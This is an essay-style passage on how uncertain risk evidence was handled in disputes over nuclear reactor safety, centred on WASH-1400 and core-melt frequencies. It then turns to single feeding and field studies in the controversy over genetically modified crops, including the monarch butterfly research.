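In the 1950s, when companies were building the first commercial reactors, nobody could check the chance of a catastrophic accident directly, the way the Department of Energy could later check its low estimate of water flow at Yucca Mountain by digging a tunnel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, spent almost twenty years looking for a figure that people would believe. Its most ambitious attempt was WASH-1400. Congress abolished the AEC before its staff had finished the study, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The NRC disowned the study's summary in January 1979.

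### The worst cases

The AEC wanted WASH-1400 to answer an earlier study, WASH-740, which Brookhaven National Laboratory produced in 1957. Congress had requested it while preparing a law to limit the industry's liability for accidents. Brookhaven imagined a reactor that suddenly lost its cooling water and whose emergency cooling and containment building also failed, and estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. This history comes from *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), which the NRC's historian wrote using internal records.

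WASH-740 became popular with opponents of nuclear power because it gave them a death toll from a government laboratory, which the AEC could counter only with a poll. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a strong supporter of the industry, asked for an update. Brookhaven's new estimates were worse because reactors had become larger and held more radioactive material. The highest was perhaps 45,000 deaths.

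The AEC then tried to find a probability that would put this toll in proportion. One contractor concluded from the little operating experience available that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 reactor-years. At that maximum rate, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10,000 trillion. The two estimates did not conflict, since the first was only an upper limit, but the AEC learned almost nothing from them about how likely a major accident was.

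The AEC did not publish the update and refused opponents' requests for it. Officials had an honest reason to hesitate, because a worst case without a probability is a poor guide to risk. But they had already published the 1957 worst case, and by withholding the larger one they left the public with a figure they knew was out of date. The promoters of nuclear power were responsible for this distortion, and withholding the update also gave their opponents a document to demand.

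### Fault trees and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures combine. It uses fault trees and event trees. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the fault tree in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. It starts with a failure, such as emergency cooling that does not start, and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a leaking pipe, and works forwards, branching at each safety system depending on whether it works. The fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding up the chances of all the paths that end in a melted core gives the total chance of a meltdown.

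Suppose a reactor springs a small leak once in 1,000 years. Two emergency pumps should then start, and either can cool the core. Each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000, so a leak in which both pumps fail happens once in 10 million years.

Real pumps may fail together because they share a power cable, a manufacturing defect or a careless mechanic. For their reactor models in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022) assume that such common causes account for 2% to 20% of failures in a safety system. If each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100 and the share is 10%, a common cause disables both 1 time in 1,000, and the total chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 1 in 925. Operators might also switch off working pumps by mistake, say 1 time in 1,000.

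| How the core melts after a leak | Chance per year if pumps fail independently | Chance per year if a tenth of pump failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pump starts | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 925,000 |
| Operators switch the pumps off | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Either | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 480,000 |

An analyst who left out both the operators and the common causes would estimate 1 in 10 million, about 21 times too low. Adding a third identical pump would hardly help. Multiplying the pumps' individual failure rates gives a 1 in 1 million chance that all three fail together, but the common cause still disables them all about once in 1,000 times.

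The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, shows that a naive calculation, which gives each generator an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, would have put the chance of losing 12 at about 1 in 100 billion.

The reactor maker General Electric (GE) used this sort of multiplication in 1966, when it combined the failure rates of three major subsystems, each once in 100 years, and announced a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A few years later the AEC and the manufacturers argued over how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. Regulators assumed the shutdown system would fail about 1 time in 1,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, pointed out that each plant had a disturbance requiring a shutdown about once a year,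 so 1,000 reactors might have one failed shutdown a year. GE put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, which would mean less than one failed shutdown every 400 billion years across the same 1,000 reactors.

GE, which sold reactors, gave an estimate that was more precise than the evidence supported, and Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called it "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

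### A study with a purpose

By 1971 the AEC needed a better answer to questions about reactor accidents. Senator Mike Gravel had asked for the unpublished update, and the AEC had promised him a new study instead. A federal court had told the agency to consider more kinds of hazard in its environmental statements, and the Environmental Protection Agency had asked why those statements left out the worst accidents. Hearings on emergency cooling, which began in January 1972, made the AEC look more like a promoter than a regulator. That March, Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, and the AEC then hired Rasmussen to lead the study.

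Tom Murley, a staff member who helped Rasmussen, recorded in a notebook what the AEC's leaders hoped for. The general manager thought the new study would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, feared it might do the opposite, and for months he resisted any estimate of how many people an accident could kill. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. Before Rasmussen's team had any results, Ramey also had the staff add a reassuring section comparing nuclear accidents with familiar risks such as cars and lifts.

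Ramey relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen presented a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects was a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock describes the figure as based more on judgement than on method. A lawyer's threat to sue had also convinced the AEC that it must release the 1965 update. In September Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected his results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC's leaders and their allies in Congress had decided the study's purpose before its results were known.

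### What Rasmussen's team found

Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times the figure officials had expected. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means one melt every 170 years instead of the expected one every 10,000 years. The final report gave one in 20,000, a trivial change given the uncertainty. In a review kept by the NRC, the regulators' staff called the draft "generally too conservative" about accident probabilities, meaning they thought accidents were less likely than Rasmussen did.

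The AEC did not simply get the answer it wanted from Rasmussen's study. Rasmussen had shared the assumption that the chance of a core melt was one in a million, but his team's fault tree analysis produced a higher estimate. The study still supported the AEC's broader message, because the team thought most core melts would do the public little or no harm.

Designers and regulators had prepared mainly for the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found more danger in small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Small leaks are less severe than large ruptures but far more frequent. In recent American data used by Ayoub and colleagues, the frequency in a pressurised water reactor is about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year for a small leak and about 1 in 170,000 for a large break. At those rates, safety systems would have to fail less than a hundredth as often after a small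 leak as after a large break for the two to be equally likely to melt the core.

### The summary and its critics

Outside the industry, people mostly read the executive summary of WASH-1400, not its fault trees. The summary grew out of Ramey's section and compared reactor accidents with air crashes, fires and meteorites. Analysts can estimate the rate of air crashes by counting them, but the reactor figures came from a new method and limited data. The summary's charts also showed only deaths soon after an accident. The anti-nuclear group CCNR points out in *All About Meltdowns* that the worst case in WASH-1400 had 3,300 prompt deaths but 45,000 fatal cancers in later decades.

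This false precision came from Rasmussen's team and the officials who wanted the comparisons. In a short history, the NRC now concedes that the team presented its low probabilities more confidently than its calculations justified. Supporters of nuclear power cited the summary when Congress considered extending the limit on the industry's liability.

The Union of Concerned Scientists assembled 13 people to examine the study and published about 200 pages of criticism as *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). It had obtained internal AEC documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Henry Kendall, the group's co-founder, accepted that engineers could estimate how often a part might fail, but doubted they had enough experience with reactors to calculate the risk of the whole plant.

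Others went much further. In *"Rasmussen Report" Is Demolished By Union of Concerned Scientists*, Friends of the Earth told readers that the study was "fatally flawed" and that the AEC had deliberately skewed it to reach a predetermined conclusion. The documents were good evidence of what the AEC hoped the study would find, but the core-melt figure is evidence that the result was not fixed in advance. Opponents added to the distortion by dismissing the whole study, which encouraged people to reject its warning about small leaks along with its comparison to meteorites.

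The NRC set up an outside review in 1977 at the urging of Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led a group of seven that included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised WASH-1400 in print, and Walter Loewenstein of EPRI, the power companies' research institute. Their report was *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

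The reviewers found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the error bounds, ignored or evaded some sound criticisms, and written so unclearly that other scientists could hardly check the work, as Hendrie told Congress. Yet they considered the method the best available and WASH-1400 the most complete single account of reactor accident probabilities.

The industry's reviewers agreed with much of this. Science Applications, Inc., a consulting firm, compared the Lewis report with EPRI's own reviews in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*. The firm thought the study's error bars were 13 times too small, which was close to Lewis's view. But it also thought the study had most likely overstated the risk, by a factor of 12, and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. Lewis's group had declined to guess the direction of the error. The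 firm's confident limit of four was hard to justify with such poor data.

### Four readings on television

Lewis, Udall, Kendall and Westinghouse's John Taylor appeared together on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report on 23 January 1979. All four accepted that the uncertainty was large but drew different conclusions from it.

Lewis said that nuclear power was no less safe than people had thought, but that they knew less about how safe it was. He wanted regulators to use the method to find weak points, and he did not think his review justified re-examining every reactor. Kendall wanted every reactor re-examined and some shut down. He argued that, with so much uncertainty, nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he added that this "may not even be true".

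Taylor predicted that wider use of the method would eventually show nuclear power to be safer than the alternatives. The review did not support that prediction. He also said that the industry's safety depended on strict engineering standards and backup systems that predated WASH-1400, so doubts about the study did not make any plant less safe.

Udall thought Rasmussen had tried to quantify things that nobody could quantify. He had requested Lewis's review and welcomed it as proof that the NRC was becoming a neutral referee, but he disagreed with one of its central recommendations, which was to quantify more.

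Kendall and Taylor also disagreed about a near miss in 1975, when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many of its backup systems. Kendall argued from such cases that backups can fail together. Taylor replied that nobody had died at Browns Ferry, which he took as a sign that the layers of protection worked. The fire was evidence both that common causes of failure were a serious danger and that the remaining equipment could still prevent a disaster, but a single fire was not enough to estimate how often it would do so.

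### Three Mile Island

Nine weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and turned off the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although engineers did not learn how much until years later.

The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had identified as important. Staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *TMI-2 Reports Summary* (1979), noted that the study had discussed the valve failure that caused the leak and the need for operators to respond correctly. But the NRC and the industry had kept concentrating on large pipe breaks. The commission's staff blamed the study for emphasising that reactors were safe, and the NRC for treating it as praise for its own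 work. They added that the NRC commissioners' criticisms of the study had left the agency's staff with little motivation to apply its method.

The reassurance probably did more harm than the dismissal. The NRC had the finding about small leaks for more than three years before the accident and endorsed the study for most of that time. It withdrew its endorsement only about ten weeks before the accident, too late for new training or equipment to make much difference.

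Using the study's best estimates, the commission's staff calculated a 13% chance that an accident would have happened by then, after about 400 reactor-years of American operation. That implies a rate of about one in 2,900 per reactor-year, much higher than the study's core-melt estimate of one in 20,000, so the staff must have counted a broader class of accidents. The core-melt estimate implied only a 2% chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years. The accident therefore supported WASH-1400's account of how reactors fail more than its estimates of how often they fail.

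### Return to favour

After Three Mile Island, the NRC began using probabilistic risk assessment as Lewis had recommended. It analysed the reliability of backup water supplies at every commercial reactor in the country. WASH-1400 had already uncovered a weakness at the Surry plant in Virginia, where a change in inspections made one major type of accident 20 times less likely. Later assessments led to new rules on failed shutdowns and total power loss. In 1988 the NRC told every plant owner to look for accident vulnerabilities, and all of them chose probabilistic risk assessment to do so.

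The Union of Concerned Scientists remained unconvinced. In *Failing the Grade*, its nuclear safety engineer, Lochbaum (2000), compared risk estimates for plants of almost identical design. Some events were estimated to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway in Missouri than at its twin, Wolf Creek in Kansas. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first estimated to be about 13 times more accident-prone than its sister plant, Sequoyah, but only twice as accident-prone after recalculation. Lochbaum also objected that the NRC was using these estimates to allow fewer inspections and tests.

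The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) answered Lochbaum in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report*, a letter to the agency's chairman. The committee said that sister plants often have different equipment and procedures, and that Lochbaum had listed thousands of rule violations without asking how many affected safety. Only about 1% of design violations in 1998 had done so. But the committee admitted that risk assessment results also depended on who did the analysis, that some assessments were deficient, and that Lochbaum had used outdated results because the public could not see the current ones.

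The committee was right that an imperfect assessment can still show which pump to fix first. But Lochbaum had the stronger argument about overall figures, at least for Watts Bar. If recalculation can reduce a thirteenfold difference to a twofold one, the original figure was a poor basis for cutting inspections.

### How many cores have melted?

By 2011 the world's reactors had run long enough for statisticians to compare the calculated figures with actual accidents. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that there is no authoritative and complete public record of accidents, so researchers have had to compile their own. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018), Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts in power reactors: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju left out the Scottish case but included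 two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues counted only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. The highest count, in the book chapter *General Conclusions*, is 11.

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Average rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
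| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

The lists compiled by Raju and by Rose and Sweeting together contain only nine different reactors, so the count of 11 probably includes experimental or demonstration plants, which are poor evidence about commercial reactors.

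Raju counted Fukushima as three core-melt accidents because each reactor there also adds to total reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting counted it as one because a single tsunami caused all three melts. Raju's choice is right for the average number of melted cores, but Rose and Sweeting's is better for the margin of error, since three melts from one tsunami provide less information than three separate accidents would. Even with Fukushima counted as one, Rose and Sweeting's 95% range for the accident rate runs from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548 reactor-years.

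The counting rule matters less in judging the industry's low figures for past reactors, which are very unlikely to have been right under either count. Wheatley and colleagues note that a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would produce an average of 0.15 melts in 15,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least five independent melts, counting Fukushima as three, would be about 1 in 1.8 million. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance of at least three is about 1 in 2,000.

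WASH-1400's estimate looks more accurate when compared with the record of the American reactors it covered. They had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, and Three Mile Island was the only core melt at an ordinary commercial plant. At WASH-1400's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was 17%, compared with 0.4% at the one in a million that officials had expected.

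Manufacturers have returned to figures near one in a million. Raju cites about 1 in 1.4 million for the EPR, designed by the French company Areva, and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. He argues that the accident record makes such numbers untenable, even if safety has improved steadily. But none of the reactors that melted down was an EPR or AP1000, so the record is stronger evidence against the method's past accuracy than against these two designs.

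The historical average also doesn't give the risk from a reactor running today. To estimate how the risk has changed, Wheatley and colleagues studied precursors, events in which the core survived but would have melted if something else had also gone wrong. Suppose there are 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 200 chance of ending in a core melt. The expected number of core melts is then 0.1, or 1 per 10,000 reactor-years.

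By this method, the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues put the later rate in the United States, Canada and northern and western Europe at around 1 in 10,000, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 for American plants with good safety systems and little exposure to earthquakes or floods. This is probably the best recent estimate for those plants, but it partly depends on the models it is supposed to test. The chance that a precursor would have become a meltdown comes from risk assessments, and the NRC's models had missed 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. One of the four researchers also worked at a nuclear plant.

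The record since Fukushima is consistent with some improvement in reactor safety but does not prove it. The world's reactors have run for roughly 6,000 more reactor-years without a reported core melt. If the old average of one melt per 3,000 reactor-years still held, and melts were independent, the chance of seeing none over that period would be about 13%. Counting Fukushima as a single accident raises that chance to about 30%.

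Much of the remaining disagreement is about dangers from outside the plant. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attribute 95% of the risk to external factors. Duffey (2024), in *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, used records of severe power cuts and other disasters to estimate how often a modern reactor would lose power and cooling long enough to damage its core. His estimate was 2 to 200 times higher than the estimates in recent licence applications, which relied on generic failure rates for equipment.

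## How single studies were used in the dispute over genetically modified crops

Researchers can feed a genetically modified (GM) crop to rats or caterpillars and get a result within weeks, whereas they cannot melt down nuclear reactors to learn how often they fail. In the dispute over GM crops, people came to treat a few small feeding experiments as tests of the whole technology's safety.

Four studies followed much the same course. Researchers reported an early result that suggested a problem. Campaigners and journalists treated it as a verdict on GM crops in general. Supporters of the crops attacked the method and sometimes the researcher, and an official body or a journal then rejected or qualified the result. By then, critics of the crops had adopted the study as proof of danger, and supporters were using it as proof that the critics could not do science.

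Some of the attacks were justified. One way to detect asymmetric scrutiny is to ask whether the critics would have raised the same objection to an equally weak study that found no harm. If not, the flaw they identified is still real, but they are probably overlooking similar flaws in research they like.

### Pusztai's potatoes

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed genetically modified potatoes grew less and had weaker immune systems. The potatoes contained a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that deters insects. He had not yet published his data. The institute suspended him within days and did not renew his contract.

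Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen published some of the results in The Lancet in October 1999. Groups of six rats had been fed for ten days on modified potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin added. Some changes in the gut lining appeared only in the rats on modified potatoes, so Ewen and Pusztai suspected that the genetic modification itself, rather than the lectin, was responsible.

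Adding lectin to ordinary potatoes was a sensible way to separate the two explanations. But the Royal Society's reviewers had already found the work flawed in design, execution and analysis. Other scientists pointed out that the diets were low in protein and that the two kinds of potato differed in composition, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the new gene. With six rats in a group, chance could also produce large differences. These objections would apply equally to a study that found no harm. The Royal Society was less even-handed when it publicly judged an unpublished report while regulators routinely relied on unpublished company studies that outsiders could not examine.

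No company ever sold the potato, so Pusztai's result was never evidence about the crops people eat. The result is also unconfirmed, because nobody has published an exact repeat of the experiment. In 2007 Morten Poulsen and colleagues fed rats rice with a snowdrop lectin gene for 90 days. They found several differences and considered none of them harmful, but said they could not tell from their design whether the rice was safe.

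### Losey's caterpillars

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the first Bt corn, which has a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The gene produces a toxin that kills the European corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into corn stalks. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Three Years Later* (2002), the agency assumed that the toxin would also harm monarch butterfly caterpillars, but it thought they would rarely be in cornfields and did not require tests on them.

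John Losey, an entomologist at Cornell University, noticed that milkweed, the only plant monarch caterpillars eat, was common in and around cornfields. He dusted some milkweed leaves with Bt corn pollen and others with ordinary corn pollen, and left a third set clean. Each set had five leaves with five caterpillars on each. After four days, 11 of the 25 caterpillars (44%) on leaves with Bt pollen had died, and none of the others had. Losey and two colleagues published the result in Nature in May 1999.

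The experiment had limits. Losey's team matched the amount of pollen to field leaves by eye, without counting grains, and the caterpillars had nothing else to eat. The ordinary pollen used for comparison came from an unrelated variety of corn. Caterpillars on the same leaf shared conditions, so 25 of them provided less information than 25 kept separately. The experiment showed that the pollen could be a hazard, as Eric Sachs of Monsanto, which sold Bt corn, acknowledged, but it could not show how many monarchs were dying on farms.

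Greenpeace protesters dressed as monarch butterflies collapsed in front of the US Capitol. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which by then worked on crops as well as reactors and climate, recalled that her group called reporters for days because it expected no action without publicity. The European Commission froze its approvals of Bt corn. Losey got about 60 media calls, according to The Scientist's *Bt or not Bt ... Transgenic Corn vs. Monarch Butterflies*, and Nature's editor had to assure journalists that his paper had been peer reviewed.

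The industry quickly paid for field research, and companies funded about 60% of the studies presented at a meeting near Chicago that November. The day before, staff of the Biotechnology Industry Organization held a conference call with some of the speakers and drafted a press release predicting that the scientists would find little danger. When a New York Times reporter asked the speakers whether they agreed with it, some did not, and an argument broke out at the meeting. The early data suggested low risk, but the industry gave its critics a good reason to distrust it by announcing the conclusion first.

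### How the monarch question was settled

In December 1999 the EPA told the companies they would have to supply data on monarchs to keep selling Bt corn. About 40 scientists from government, universities, companies and environmental groups met in Kansas City in February 2000 to agree on the questions. The US Department of Agriculture's research service and an industry consortium each put $100,000 into a fund. A committee made up of Sachs, Mellon, a government official and two university scientists chose the projects. Losey and John Obrycki, another entomologist who had found harm, joined the research team.

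The researchers split the risk into toxicity (how much pollen harms a caterpillar) and exposure (how many caterpillars encounter that much). For the main types of Bt corn, they saw no clear harm below about 1,000 grains per square centimetre of leaf. They then counted the pollen on milkweed in and near cornfields. The Agricultural Research Service's *Butterflies and Bt Corn* gives the results.

| Position of the milkweed | Average grains per cm² | Share of 1,000 grains |
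|---|---|---|
| Inside the cornfield | 170.6 | 17% |
| Edge of the field | 63.1 | 6% |
| 1 metre outside | 35.4 | 4% |
| 2 metres outside | 14.2 | 1% |
| 4–5 metres outside | 8.1 | 1% |

About 95% of leaf samples had fewer than 600 grains. A single rainfall removed 86% of the pollen from plants outside one field.

Exposure also depends on place and timing. Suppose that half of a region's caterpillars live in cornfields, that a quarter of the fields are Bt corn, and that 20% of the caterpillars are young while the corn sheds pollen. Then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2.5%, of the region's caterpillars would be exposed to Bt pollen at the vulnerable age. Researchers measured the 20% overlap in Maryland. The overlap was 15% in Iowa, about 40% in Minnesota and Wisconsin, and 62% in Ontario.

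Sears, Hellmich and colleagues (2001), in *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations*, concluded that the effect on monarch populations was negligible. Mark Sears estimated that fewer than 1% of North American monarchs would be exposed to enough pollen at the right time to stunt their growth even slightly. The exception was an early type called Event 176, whose pollen affected caterpillars at only 10 grains per square centimetre. It never covered more than 2% of corn acres, and its maker was already withdrawing it. Karen Oberhauser, one of the researchers, thought it was luck that so little had been planted, since the EPA had allowed farmers to plant far more.

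A simpler calculation might have identified the problem earlier. *A Screening Level Approach for Nontarget Insect Risk Assessment* (Wolt, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) estimated the danger from Event 176 using mostly older data on pollen and the sensitivity of other caterpillar species. It predicted 2,111 pollen grains per square centimetre at the field's edge, more than 30 times the number later measured, but correctly placed the risk inside the field or within about a metre of it. Two of the four researchers worked for Dow AgroSciences, which had an interest in showing that simple assessments were good enough.

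In September 2001 four members of the research team, Oberhauser, Obrycki, Losey and Laura Jesse, asked the EPA to renew Bt corn for only one year. They were worried that anthers, the parts of the plant that make pollen, sometimes fall on milkweed and contain more toxin than pollen does. The other researchers replied that young caterpillars were too small to eat whole anthers, and that laboratory pollen had seemed more toxic when it was contaminated with ground-up anthers. The EPA renewed the corn for more than a year but requested studies of longer exposure.

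Those studies did find harm. Dively, Rose and colleagues (2004), in *Effects on monarch butterfly larvae*, found that 23.7% fewer caterpillars became adults when exposed to Bt pollen for as long as corn sheds it. Few caterpillars were exposed for that long (about 2.5%, judging from the study's figures), so the extra deaths came to 0.6% across the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region. About half of the breeding population lives there, so the overall loss would be 0.3% if Bt pollen killed no monarchs elsewhere. Drought and winter weather cause far larger changes in monarch numbers.

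Sachs and Mellon both praised the process, although they still disagreed about GM crops. They had agreed on the questions before anyone knew the answers, and each could object to a poor project before it received money. The researchers used the same methods, so neither camp could easily pick out a favourable field site. The EPA's deadline also gave the companies a strong reason to cooperate.

The main weakness was the public's limited access to the data. The researchers feared that early release would keep journals from publishing their papers, so the companies gave the data to the EPA as confidential business information. After protests, the agency opened ten reading rooms where visitors could look at the data but not discuss them publicly. Only Greenpeace and the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, visited the rooms.

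### What the camps kept from the monarch study

The papers came out in the week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few people outside the field heard about them. Prospect's *The butterfly flap* describes Greenpeace and other groups still citing the monarch experiment four years after it appeared, during a British consultation on GM crops. Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, had earlier announced that a field study confirmed Losey's result. In that study, *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen*, Hansen Jesse and Obrycki (2000) found that 20% of caterpillars on leaves naturally dusted with Bt pollen died within 48 hours. The result was worth following up, but the study did not measure how much of the monarch population was at risk.

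Supporters of the crops also kept using the study. The Parrott Lab's *GMO corn kills monarch butterflies*, a page from a University of Georgia plant laboratory, calls it the original "GMO junk science" paper. The page rightly criticizes the study for not measuring the dose, but its claim that pollen and monarchs overlap very little in time is wrong for Ontario and Minnesota. Losey's critics wanted realistic field data from him, yet the EPA had approved the corn without any monarch data. It had relied on an assumption that proved partly false when researchers found many monarch eggs on milkweed inside the fields.

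Another GM trait, tolerance of the weedkiller glyphosate, may have harmed monarchs more. In a paper published online in 2012, Oberhauser and John Pleasants, who had both worked on the 2001 studies, estimated that milkweed in the Midwest had declined by 58% between 1999 and 2010. They attributed this mainly to farmers spraying glyphosate on tolerant crops. Other researchers dispute how much of the monarch's decline the loss of milkweed explains.

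### Modified genes in Mexican maize

Mexico stopped approving GM maize for planting in 1998 to protect its thousands of local varieties, but continued to import it as food. In November 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in Nature that they had found modified DNA in local maize from the mountains of Oaxaca. A DNA sequence common in GM crops appeared in four of six local cobs. They also claimed that fragments of the foreign DNA had scattered to unpredictable places in the maize genome.

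Critics soon showed that the evidence that the foreign DNA had scattered through the genome was probably an artefact. The method Quist and Chapela used to find DNA next to the foreign sequence can also copy unrelated stretches of the genome. Other laboratories could check this objection, and it would have applied equally to a paper that favoured the industry. In April 2002 Nature's editor announced that the evidence did not justify the original publication, although the journal never formally retracted the paper.

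Many people then dismissed the whole study, including the simpler claim that modified DNA was present. Chapela had opposed a $25 million research agreement between a Berkeley department and the crop company Novartis, and some critics had ties to that department. The Guardian reported that some of the first online attacks were posted under invented identities, and it traced the messages to a public relations firm that worked for Monsanto. This helps explain why Chapela's supporters distrusted the criticism of the study's method, though it doesn't make that criticism wrong. Sarewitz used the case to illustrate how ecologists and molecular biologists can value different evidence.

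Later surveys gave conflicting results. Sol Ortiz-García and colleagues tested seeds from 870 Oaxacan plants collected in 2003 and 2004 and found no modified DNA. In 2009 Alma Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues reported finding it at three of 23 places sampled in 2001, and again at some of those three in 2004. The modified genes were probably present in only some places, so a survey could easily miss them. Quist and Chapela were probably right that the maize contained modified genes and wrong that the genes had scattered through its genome. Neither claim showed that the maize was dangerous to eat, but many Mexicans cared about the local varieties for other reasons. In March 2025 Mexico put a ban on planting GM maize in its constitution.

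### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, and his colleagues published a two-year study of 200 rats in Food and Chemical Toxicology. They fed some of the rats NK603, a Monsanto corn that tolerates the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, grown with or without Roundup. Others drank water containing Roundup. Each sex had nine treated groups of ten rats and one control group of ten. Séralini's team reported more tumours and earlier deaths in the treated groups, and included photographs of rats with very large tumours. Reporters who wanted an early copy had to agree not to consult other scientists before publication.

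The groups were too small to support these conclusions. The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, which often develop tumours in old age without treatment. Two of the ten untreated females died early, compared with seven of ten in the treated group with the most early deaths. If treatment had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided), and this was the most extreme of nine comparisons. All nine relied on the same ten untreated females. If 40% of females would have died early on any diet, there was a 17% chance that two or fewer of those ten would do so, and most of the treated groups would then have looked worse by comparison.

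The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study as inadequate, and the journal's editor, Wallace Hayes, retracted it in November 2013. Hayes found no fraud but called the results inconclusive. That was an unusual reason to retract a paper, because many small, inconclusive feeding studies remain in print. Documents from American lawsuits later showed that a Monsanto scientist had encouraged letters of complaint to the journal, and that Hayes had signed a consulting agreement with the company in 2012. Hayes said he was not under contract when he decided to retract the paper.

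Critics also attacked the choice of rat, although Monsanto's own safety study of NK603 had used the same strain. This was less inconsistent than Séralini's supporters suggested, because Monsanto's study lasted only 90 days and most spontaneous tumours appear later. A two-year cancer study needs much larger groups, usually with at least 50 rats of each sex.

Another journal republished the paper in June 2014. Kenya had banned imports of GM food in November 2012, citing the study, and did not lift the ban until October 2022. By then, larger experiments had contradicted the study's conclusions about the corn.

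### Larger trials and the 2016 review

The European Union and the French government paid for three sets of trials after the dispute. The GRACE project fed rats MON810, a Bt corn, for up to a year. The French project GMO90+ fed them MON810 or NK603 for six months. G-TwYST, the most direct test of Séralini's claims about corn, fed rats NK603 for two years, with 50 rats of each sex per group in its cancer study. None of the three found harm attributable to the modified corn.

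G-TwYST used a different strain of rat and did not repeat Séralini's tests of Roundup in drinking water, so it did not address every claim in his paper, but it was much better evidence about the corn. Its researchers also advised against requiring long feeding trials for every GM crop unless there was a specific reason to suspect harm. This is sensible because animals can eat only so much corn before their diet becomes unbalanced, which makes whole foods hard to test.

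In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications on GM crops. It found no substantiated evidence that foods from the GM crops then on sale were riskier than conventional foods. It also compared disease rates in North America with those in western Europe, where people eat much less GM food, and found no pattern that suggested harm. These comparisons could miss a small effect, since the two regions' diets and medical records also differ in many other ways.

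The committee was less positive about the crops' effects on farming. It found that weeds resistant to glyphosate had become a serious problem and that GM crops had not clearly made American yields rise faster. Even so, opponents accused the committee of favouring the industry. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of its 20 members had undisclosed financial conflicts of interest, but the Academies disputed this.

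### Reasons for distrust

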